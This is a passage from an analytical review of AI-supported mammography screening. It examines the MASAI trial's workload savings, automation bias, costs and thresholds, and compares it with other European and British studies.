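| Consensus meetings (two readings each) | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Sum | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Published total | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Only the number of second readings (second row) differs much between the groups. As long as a radiologist reads every examination, the number of first readings (first row) stays the same, so the saving cannot go much beyond half. If the AI group had had no second readings and just as many consensus meetings, the saving would have been 48%.

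A screening programme can choose to reduce reading workload by less than MASAI did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, attributes the workload reduction to where the operator sets the triage threshold, rather than to the technology itself. Linköping University Hospital, which introduced the same software in 2021, uses two readers for examinations with AI scores of 8 to 10. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) based a cost model on that rule in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* and calculated 34% fewer readings.

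### From readings to hours

The MASAI team did not measure reading time. In 2023, Lång and colleagues estimated that the 36,886 readings saved among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months, assuming 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, the saving in the full trial would be about six months. It would be more than ten months at 29 examinations an hour, the average for radiologists in Linköping's region. If all of the roughly 780,000 women screened in Sweden each year had AI-supported reading, the time saved would equal the work of 7 to 13 radiologists reading only mammograms.

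These estimates assume that every reading takes the same amount of time. The second readings that the AI procedure removed were mostly of unremarkable images, which are probably quicker to read than average. The remaining readings might take longer, because a radiologist reading alone may be more careful and because examinations with scores of 8 to 10 require a second look with the detection marks switched on.

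Experiments disagree on whether AI support speeds up reading. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, timed radiologists from when the images appeared until they decided whether to flag them. The average for a double reading fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 seconds with it. An earlier study that they cite found an increase, from 63 to 72 seconds. Applied to MASAI's reading counts, the first result would mean a 65% saving in hours and the second a 36% saving.

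Radiologists sent 3.8% of examinations in the AI group to a consensus meeting, compared with 3.7% in the control group. The MASAI team had worried that the AI would lead to more meetings, because radiologists would want to discuss its marks or would feel anxious about deciding alone. Extra meetings could have used up some of the time saved.

Each recall takes far more of a radiologist's time than a reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would raise radiologists' work on recalls from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years, which would outweigh the time saved by replacing one of the two readers. In MASAI, the recall rate was only slightly higher with AI, so most of the time saved on reading should remain.

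### The case for showing radiologists the score

Automation bias can lead a radiologist to accept a false mark and recall a healthy woman, or to look less carefully when the score is low and miss a cancer. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) illustrate the second mistake in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* with the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, quickly signs it off as normal and overlooks a small tumour.

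The MASAI procedure offers little protection against this, since only one radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Cancer is also so rare at low scores that the radiologist has few reminders to stay alert.

The MASAI team nevertheless showed radiologists the score from the start, hoping for what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Cancer is more common among women with high scores, so the same finding is more likely to be cancer in those women, and it makes sense to recall them more readily. Suppose a faint shadow appears 20 times as often in women with cancer as in women without. At scores of 1 to 7, where radiologists found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with this shadow has about a 0.4% chance of having cancer. Among women who scored 10 but were not flagged as extra high risk, the rate was 30 per 1,000, and a woman with the same shadow has about a 38%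 chance.

This calculation treats the radiologist's impression and the AI's score as independent evidence, but both come from the same image. If the software gave a high score because of the shadow, a radiologist who then takes the shadow more seriously because of the score counts the shadow twice. A low score is also misleading when the software has missed a tumour, which is when the radiologist's own judgement matters most.

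The false-positive results do not clearly support the team's hypothesis. Lång and colleagues expected fewer false positives at low scores, where single reading should also have reduced them, but the two groups had almost the same total. An increase at high scores could have offset a decrease at low scores, but the team has not published a breakdown by score for the control group. Among women aged 60 and over, the false-positive rate was higher with AI.

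Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias. The rate is reasonable evidence that radiologists did not simply accept false marks, and they also overruled most of the extra-high-risk flags. But it does not show whether they read exams with low AI scores less carefully, which would reduce false positives and increase missed cancers.

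The interval cancer counts make a large harm of that kind unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one, because better detection at high scores could hide it. Invasive lobular cancer, which is often hard to see on a mammogram, was the one major type that radiologists found less often at screening with AI (31 cases compared with 40, ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23). This could be due to too much trust in low scores, the lack of a second reader, or chance.

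### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have tested automation bias more directly by giving radiologists incorrect AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

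| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The danger is smaller in ordinary screening than in the experiment, where nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers. A wrong category also does not always lead to a wrong decision about recall. In MASAI, radiologists looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, although they already knew its score.

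A pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a similar gap. Radiologists were right in 78% of decisions when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Some of that gap probably arises because images the AI misreads are also hard for people. Even so, radiologists were right slightly more often overall when they consulted the AI (65%) than when they did not (61%).

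*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it, which avoided the problem of comparing different images. In 14 cases the AI missed a cancer, and in another 14 it marked a healthy breast. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

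When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second, which suggests a less thorough search. When the AI wrongly marked the mammograms of healthy women, the readers unexpectedly cleared more of these women with AI than without it, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

Both changes mean that the readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Since the round with AI always came second, part of the fall in sensitivity could be due to readers becoming more reluctant to recall women in general. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI. Still, the fall was large and suggests that experienced readers are more at risk of error when the AI fails to mark a cancer than when it marks something that isn't one.

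Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same imbalance in a study where half of the women had cancer. After seeing the AI's assessment, the first and second readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times. In 57 of the withdrawals, the woman had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a much larger share of the withdrawn suspicions would be false alarms. The readers deferred to the AI more often on subtle signs, such as a distortion of the tissue, than on calcifications.

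Among the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group, radiologists found six cancers in examinations that the AI scored 1 to 7. If these low scores reduced the radiologists' sensitivity as much as missing marks did in the British experiment, a rough calculation suggests that they would have found about 11 without that effect, or about five more. The AI group as a whole had 41 more screen-detected cancers than the control group, so automation bias on this scale would harm a few women but would not cancel the overall gain in detection.

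Standard double reading may be open to the same influence, because second readers in Skåne see the first reader's opinion. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### Whether radiologists lose skill

Long use of AI could also make radiologists worse at reading without it. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found only one study that tested this directly in physicians, a study of colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after,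 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall might reflect a loss of skill or attention, but the study had no control group. The patients examined without AI, the season or the clinics' routines may have differed between the two periods. The study also cannot show whether the effect lasts. Colonoscopy differs from mammography because the endoscopist has to steer the instrument while searching.

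MASAI was poorly suited to detecting such a loss. Recruitment lasted only 20 months, and the radiologists kept doing about half their reading sessions without AI, which they would not do in a programme that used AI for everyone. Nearly all of them had also learned to read mammograms before the trial, whereas future trainees may use AI from the start.

If the trial radiologists lost skill, detection in the control group should have fallen over time, which would have made AI-supported reading look better. The control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 40,024 women and about 4.6 among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

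Reliance may also grow as radiologists get used to the software. Hernström and colleagues mention growing trust in the AI as a possible reason for the rise in detection during the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could encourage over-reliance. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, says radiologists used to a good system might not notice if a software update made it worse. The trial covered one screening round with a single software version, so it could not test these possibilities.

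### What the AI procedure costs

Cost-effectiveness was one of MASAI's planned outcomes. Hernström and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the analysis was under way, but the team does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

The direct costs can be estimated from MASAI's counts and the prices that Lyth and colleagues obtained from Linköping. A reading there costs €2.7, a recall €371 and the AI licence €1.9 per examination.

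| Change with AI, per woman screened | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0.92 fewer readings | −€2.5 |
| AI licence | +€1.9 |
| 0.0015 more recalls | +€0.6 |
| Balance | about €0 |

At these prices, the procedure frees radiologists' time but saves no money. The calculation also leaves out the cost of connecting the software to hospital systems and checking its performance. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, estimate that computer systems, governance and staff oversight cost £3.89 per examination in Britain, nearly twice the £2.02 they give for the licence fee. If these costs were similar in Sweden, the AI would cost more than it saves on reading mammograms.

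A larger saving would have to come from treatment, if earlier detection spares some women expensive care for advanced cancer. Lyth and colleagues modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. In their model, AI-supported screening saved €59,320 in total and added 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. Screening cost slightly more, so the whole saving came from cancer care.

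That result depends on Lyth and colleagues' assumption that each additional cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer, with no overdiagnosis. MASAI's later data do not support this assumption, which roughly halved interval cancers in the model, compared with an uncertain 12% reduction in MASAI. AI was both cheaper and better for health in 95.2% of the model's simulations, which varied the inputs but kept the same assumption.

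Overdiagnosis could cancel the saving, because treating harmless cancers also costs money. In the model, the first year of treatment costs about €12,650. The AI group in MASAI had 1.2 more cancers diagnosed per 1,000 women than the control group. If about a third of these extra cancers were overdiagnosed, and the same happened in every round, first-year treatment alone would cancel the €59,320 saving. If almost all of them would have been found later anyway, much of the saving could be real, though it would probably be smaller than modelled.

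Hill and Roadevin used results from the earlier Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. In their model, replacing one of two readers with AI saved £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited, while adding AI to two readers cost £73 more. They priced one reading at £25.11, several times the Swedish figure, so removing a reader saved far more than it would at the Swedish price. The health gain was 0.00019 QALYs per woman, or less than two hours of healthy life.

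*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) modelled 10,000 women from the age of 50, with screening every two years until 69 and 40% attendance. In the model, replacing one of two radiologists with AI, at 5 Singapore dollars (SGD) per examination, saved about SGD 316,000 and added 15.9 QALYs. The result was most sensitive to specificity, which Goh and colleagues set at 96.8% with AI and 95.4% with two radiologists, based on earlier tests of the software. MASAI found no difference in specificity, so a programme with similar results would not get the savings from fewer false alarms.

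By contrast, *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* modeled adding AI to tomosynthesis for women aged 40 to 74 in the United States and found that it was not cost-effective in 98% of simulations at a limit of $100,000 per QALY. Each additional QALY cost $303,279. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, so AI adds an expense without replacing a second reader.

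| Model | Role of the AI | QALYs gained per 1,000 women | Lifetime cost per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Removes the second reader at scores of 1 to 7 | 10.8 | €59,320 less |
| Britain | Replaces one of two readers | 0.19 | £31,070 less |
| Singapore | Replaces one of two readers | 1.6 | SGD 31,600 less |
| United States | Added to existing reading | 3.1 | $936,430 more |

The models differ in screening ages, attendance and prices, so the rows are not directly comparable. But the AI saved money only where it replaced a reader, and the largest health gain came from the model that assumed the largest fall in interval cancers.

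## What other studies of AI in breast screening found

MASAI tested one program with one team of radiologists in southern Sweden. Studies in Germany, Denmark, Stockholm and Britain have tested other software and other ways of using it, and in nearly all of them radiologists found more cancers at screening with AI. But none of these studies randomly assigned women to reading with or without AI, and most report only detection and recalls, not interval cancers.

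### Germany: radiologists chose when to use the AI

The largest study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 who attended screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues compared 260,739 examinations read with AI support to 201,079 read without it (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read every examination in both groups, so PRAIM tested what AI adds to double reading, not whether it can replace a reader. At least one author works for Vara, the German company that makes the software.

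The software labelled the 57% of examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the images without help. If they found nothing, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted about half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group, though the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

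For each examination, radiologists could open either the AI viewer or their usual one. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels before choosing a viewer. Some read the labelled examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better zoom functions and made consensus meetings easier. Examinations more likely to show cancer therefore tended to be in the control group, which made the AI look less effective. Some pairs of radiologists also used the AI far more than others, and pairs can differ in how readily they recall women.

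To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues weighted each examination by its estimated chance of being in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI for 900 of 1,000 examinations labelled normal. Each of the 900 then counts as 0.1 of an examination and each of the other 100 as 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 90 examinations.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
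|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so the findings depend heavily on the statistical model. The model accounts for the pair of radiologists and the "normal" label, but treats all unlabelled examinations alike, from unremarkable to highly suspicious. The true benefit could be larger than 17.6% if radiologists mainly avoided the AI viewer for the most suspicious images, or smaller if some turned to it when they were unsure.

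Eisemann and colleagues checked the model by replacing the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, close to zero, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

The additional cancers also raise more concern about overdiagnosis than those in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for about 60% of the total increase, compared with 30% in MASAI. Invasive cancers rose by only 7.8%, and the confidence interval included no change (−4.3% to 21.3%). With AI, radiologists found more invasive cancers of the lowest grade and fewer of the highest.

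PRAIM did not measure how much work the AI saved, because the team could not time readings in the control group. In the AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The calculation does not show how many interval cancers would have followed. Data on interval cancers need two to three years of follow-up and are not in the 2025 report.

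### Denmark: before and after the AI

Wang and colleagues compared screening results in Denmark's Capital Region before and after AI became part of routine screening. They report that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Radiologists recalled 20.5% fewer women and did 33.5% fewer readings. As in MASAI, they did fewer readings because less suspicious examinations had one reader instead of two. The size of the reduction implies that about two-thirds of examinations had a single reader.

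In a before-and-after comparison, differences between the two periods can have causes other than the AI. The women screened in the second period may have been older, or more of them may have been attending for the first time. If they had waited longer since their last mammogram, more cancers would have had time to grow. The radiologists, the equipment and how readily women are recalled can also change.

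*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Aberdeen, ordinary double reading without AI found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in 2023, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. This 21% rise is larger than the 17% rise in Denmark. The researchers suggest that cancer may have become more common, that the pandemic had delayed screening, or that radiologists read more carefully because they knew about the study. Chance may also have played a part, since the 2023 figure is based on only 106 cancers.

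A higher cancer rate could explain the rise in detection in Denmark, but not the fall in false positives. Radiologists there probably read mammograms differently in the second period, though the comparison cannot show that the AI was the reason. The Danish false-positive rate also had more room to fall than the rate in MASAI, which was about 1.45% in both groups.

### Both methods on the same women

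Researchers can avoid differences between groups by applying both screening methods to every woman. ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study that added AI as a third reader, did this, so its researchers could count how many cancers two radiologists would have found and how many one radiologist and the AI would have found.

According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women (3 to 6%). Replacing one radiologist with AI would roughly halve the number of readings, not counting consensus meetings. In the study, both radiologists still read every mammogram, so it could not show how either would read alone.

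This design allows a precise comparison of detection, but not of interval cancers. If only the second radiologist notices a tumour, the woman is treated, so nobody can observe whether her cancer would have surfaced before the next screening had the AI replaced that radiologist. The interval cancers that do occur are those missed by all three readers or dismissed at the consensus meeting.

The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used the same approach, with essentially the same software as MASAI. It followed 15,356 women at six sites, whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and the AI. Every examination with a risk score of 10 went to a consensus meeting. An additional reader can only add to the cancers the others have found, so what matters is how many it adds and with what drawbacks.

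Double reading found 105 cancers, and the AI found 10 more (an increase of 9.5%, 95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.8%). Examinations sent to consensus rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. That is about 15 additional recalls for each additional cancer, compared with about one in MASAI.

Nine of the 10 cancers found only by the AI were invasive, but all nine resembled slow-growing luminal A cancers, and none had spread to the lymph nodes. The AI gave scores below 10 to 13 of the 115 cancers, including four triple-negative ones. These numbers are small, but they do not suggest that the AI specifically detects dangerous tumours.

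The study offers some reassurance about invasive lobular cancer, which radiologists in MASAI found slightly less often with AI. The AI in this study gave 13 of 14 lobular cancers the highest score, while the average radiologist flagged about 7. If the same holds in Sweden, the difference in MASAI is more likely due to chance or the lack of a second reader than to a weakness in the software. The 14 exclude any lobular cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

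The researchers also calculated that four or five of the 115 cancers would have been missed if the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists. The AI scored these cancers below 10, and only one radiologist noticed each of them. Such cancers could also be missed under MASAI's triage rule.

In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues used a different program, Mia, in the GEMINI study of 10,889 women. After two radiologists had read the mammograms in the usual way, the AI flagged 1,345 examinations that they had cleared. Further review led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, adding 10.4% to the 106 cancers already found. Seven of the 11 were invasive. Reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, most often because the image had not changed noticeably since the woman's previous mammogram.

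Adding the extra review alone increased workload and recalls. To see whether AI could also save work, de Vries and colleagues simulated removing the second radiologist whenever the first radiologist and the AI agreed that a woman did not need a recall. Combined with the additional review, this would have kept the 10.4% gain in detection, with 0.8% fewer recalls and up to 31% fewer readings. The saving falls to 19% if three people take part in each review. The 11 additional cancers were actually diagnosed, but the workload saving was calculated by assuming that radiologists would read the same way under the new procedure.

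### Interval cancers and the decisions that follow an AI flag

Two British studies from March 2026 used old mammograms to examine whether AI could have caught cancers that were diagnosed later. Both tested software from Google, whose employees are among the authors. Britain screens women every three years, so interval cancers have more time to appear than in Sweden.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, analysed the mammograms of 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months. The AI flagged 25.0% of the 336 interval cancers (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 30.0%). It marked the correct location in 58% of those it flagged, or about 15% of all interval cancers, compared with 19% in the 2021 Swedish study that helped motivate MASAI.

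In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut total reading time by 32% and raised the number of flagged cancers by 18 to 20%. The increase was measured before arbitration, so it includes cancers in women whom the radiologists might not then have recalled.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested that step by asking 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 cases from two London screening centres. The 45,602 women in the analysis appear to be largely the same as those from two of the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study, so the two studies' results are not independent.

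| Share of cancers flagged | Two readers, before arbitration | One reader and AI, before arbitration | Two readers, after arbitration | One reader and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at this screening (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, one reader and the AI flagged more than twice as many interval cancers as two readers did. Arbitration removed almost all of that advantage, leaving 12 of 136 interval cancers flagged with AI and 8 without it. If the recalls had taken place at the time, interval cancers would have fallen from 128 to 124, or by about 3%.

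The readers overruled the AI in 93 cases in which it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer, including 28 interval cancers. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. Of those 84, the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 and only the cancer in 24. Readers have good reason to dismiss a mark on healthy tissue, even if a cancer elsewhere in the breast later proves the AI's recall correct.

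The result helps explain why software that flags many future interval cancers may prevent only a few. It does not predict MASAI's outcome, because radiologists in that trial used different software and saw the risk score before they read the images. A true reduction of 3% would also be well within MASAI's confidence interval.

Newer software will not necessarily do better on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share was 45.0% with version 1.7 and 44.5% with version 2.1.

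Warren and colleagues found that the AI reduced the number of ordinary readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images it could not process. But arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and by 142% at the other, which had previously arbitrated only when readers disagreed. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the AI reduced the total time spent on readings and arbitrations by about 40%. Overall detection and recall rates did not differ significantly from those with two human readers.

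Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI in the background at 12 London sites, without showing its results to the radiologists. It initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had set the recall threshold using images from 2016, and both the women screened and the images had changed by 2023. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A threshold that works well on past mammograms may therefore not work in a clinic today.

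Interval cancer results from GEMINI require a full three-year follow-up. As in ScreenTrustCAD, they will show how many cancers the whole procedure missed, but not how many each method would have missed alone.

Further randomised trials, such as AIMS Norway, would test MASAI's result more directly. England launched the EDITH trial in November 2026 and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

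### ScreenTrustMRI: using AI to select women for another examination

ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial in Stockholm published in The Lancet on 30 November 2026, found far fewer interval cancers, but AI had a different role than in MASAI. The trial used AI to identify women who might have cancer even though radiologists had cleared their mammograms, then tested whether an additional MRI examination helped them.

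The software, AISmartDensity, combines three assessments of a mammogram: the woman's underlying risk, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and any suspicious signs. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the software analysed the images of 59,810 women with normal results and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk. Of these, 1,315 agreed to join the trial. The researchers developed the software themselves, and it has no regulatory approval for clinical use.

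Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. They assigned 663 women to MRI, and 559 had it. The MRI led to a cancer diagnosis in 36 women, or 64.4 per 1,000 examinations. In DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, the figure was 16.5 per 1,000. In Stockholm, 95 of the 559 women (17%) had an MRI finding that needed further investigation, and 71 had a biopsy. About half of the biopsies found cancer.

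The main outcome combined three signs of delayed detection over 27 months: an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives rates of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. In groups of this size, that is roughly 3 women compared with 17. A rough calculation from these counts gives a ratio of 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.6. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

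The combined outcome does not seem to count cancers found by the additional MRI. Three of those 36 cancers had spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours measured 17 mm or more, so including them would have raised the rate above 4.8. Excluding them fits an outcome meant to capture delayed detection, but it also means the low rate does not show that all cancers in the MRI group were small.

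Most of the difference came from interval cancers. Hall reports 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women with MRI, compared with 4.1 fewer in DENSE. The DENSE figure appears to cover only women who had the MRI, since the reduction among all women offered it was about 2.5 per 1,000. If the Stockholm figure also covers only women who had the MRI, the comparison is not purely randomised, because women who accept an MRI may differ from those who decline.

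These results cannot be set directly against the 12% in MASAI:

- In MASAI, AI changed how radiologists read a mammogram that every woman already had. In ScreenTrustMRI, women in one group had an MRI as well.
- MASAI included nearly everyone who attended screening. ScreenTrustMRI included only women whom the AI had rated as high risk, so there were many more cancers to find per 1,000 women.
- Both groups in ScreenTrustMRI had high AI scores. The trial therefore measured the effect of MRI in these women, not the effect of using AI instead of another way of selecting them.

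Separate evidence suggests that the AI selected the right women. Among those it rated as low risk, just under 3 per 1,000 had a delayed diagnosis, compared with 26 per 1,000 in the high-risk group without MRI. If the trial's participants were typical, the 7.6% of women at high risk would account for about 40% of all delayed diagnoses, and the other 60% would occur in women the programme would not offer an MRI. But participants may not be typical, since women with a family history of breast cancer may have been more willing to join.

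For every 10,000 women with normal mammograms, the software would rate about 760 as high risk. If a third of them, about 250 women, had an MRI and benefited as much as the women in the trial, there would be about 5 fewer interval cancers, and more than 40 women would need further investigation. MASAI's best estimate was 2 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, without any additional examination. A programme could use both methods, though AI-supported reading might already catch some of the cancers that MRI would find.

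Gudmundsson writes that the researchers still need longer follow-up to see whether earlier detection reduces deaths, and that they have yet to study cost-effectiveness.

### The studies side by side

Except for ScreenTrustMRI, the percentages below compare AI-supported reading with double reading without AI. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Study | Use of the AI | Design | Cancers found | Recalls | Workload | Interval cancers |
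|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Triage, scores and marks | Randomised | +29% | +8% | 44% fewer readings | −12%, compatible with no change |
| PRAIM | Support for two readers | Radiologists chose | +17.6%, adjusted | −2.5%, adjusted | — | No results in 2025 report |
| Denmark | Triage and support | Before and after | +17% | −20.5% | 33.5% fewer readings | — |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one reader | Both methods on the same women | +4% | −4% | About half the readings | Design cannot compare them |
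| German third-reader study | Added to two readers | Both methods on the same women | +9.5% | +22% | 61% more consensus cases | Design cannot compare them |
| GEMINI | Additional review, plus triage | Same women, partly simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | Up to 31% fewer readings | Follow-up not complete |
| Kelly and colleagues | Replaced second reader | Old images, simulated | +18 to 20% before arbitration | — | 32% less reading time | AI alone flagged 25% |
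| Warren and colleagues | Replaced second reader | Old images, new arbitration | +3%, not significant | −7%, not significant | About 40% less reading time | 8.8% flagged, compared with 5.9% |
| ScreenTrustMRI | Selected women for MRI | Randomised to MRI or no MRI | 64 per 1,000 MRI examinations | 17% of MRI examinations needed follow-up | One additional MRI per woman | 19.4 fewer per 1,000 selected women |

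## What a screening programme must decide before using the AI

A programme that buys the same software may get a different result, because MASAI tested the software with one make of X-ray machine, one team of radiologists and one triage rule. Each programme has to choose or check these for itself.

### Whether the trial applies

The trial had a single reading centre, GE machines, one software version and radiologists who mostly had more than five years of experience. Another Swedish region with similar equipment can apply the results fairly directly. Elsewhere, the software may perform differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading without a radiologist and found an average AUC of about 0.89, which means the software scores a random examination with cancer higher than a random one without cancer about 89% of the time. In a new setting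 the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither study year nor study design explained the spread.

MASAI has no data on ethnicity, so a programme has to look to other studies. Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences in how Google's software performed across ethnic groups in Britain, but some groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

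The time between screenings matters too. Sweden screens women every 18 to 24 months and Britain every three years, so a cancer missed in Britain has longer to grow. In Kelly and colleagues' data, 2.9 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, compared with 1.76 in MASAI's control group. An 18% increase, the upper limit of MASAI's confidence interval, would mean about 5 more interval cancers per 10,000 women in Britain and 3 in Sweden. But when AI-supported reading catches a cancer that would otherwise be missed, it could be found up to three years earlier in Britain, compared with two in Sweden.

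In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. MASAI's triage rule would add a second reading for about 8% of women. The trial also cannot show whether AI helps a radiologist who reads alone, because it had no group in which one radiologist read without AI. Many American clinics also use tomosynthesis, for which Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, found too little evidence to recommend AI.

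### Where to set the threshold

A programme that uses triage must decide which scores lead to a second reader. The table shows the trade-off for the software version used in MASAI. The table uses the scores of 117,709 Norwegian examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* and leaves out consensus meetings.

| Scores with two readers | Share of examinations | Reduction in readings | Screen-detected cancers left to one reader |
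|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (MASAI) | 10.2% | 45% | 95 of 737 (13%) |
| 9–10 | 21.5% | 39% | 50 of 737 (7%) |
| 8–10 (Linköping) | 31.9% | 34% | 32 of 737 (4%) |

A single radiologist would still find most of the cancers in the last column. Switching from MASAI's rule to Linköping's loses about a quarter of the saving, but a third as many cancers are read by only one radiologist.

These figures come from Siemens machines. On other machines, the same threshold can select a very different share of women. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another company's software, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. A single threshold flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. The flagged mammograms included 60 of the 62 screen-detected cancers on Siemens machines,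 but only 21 of the 33 on Philips machines.

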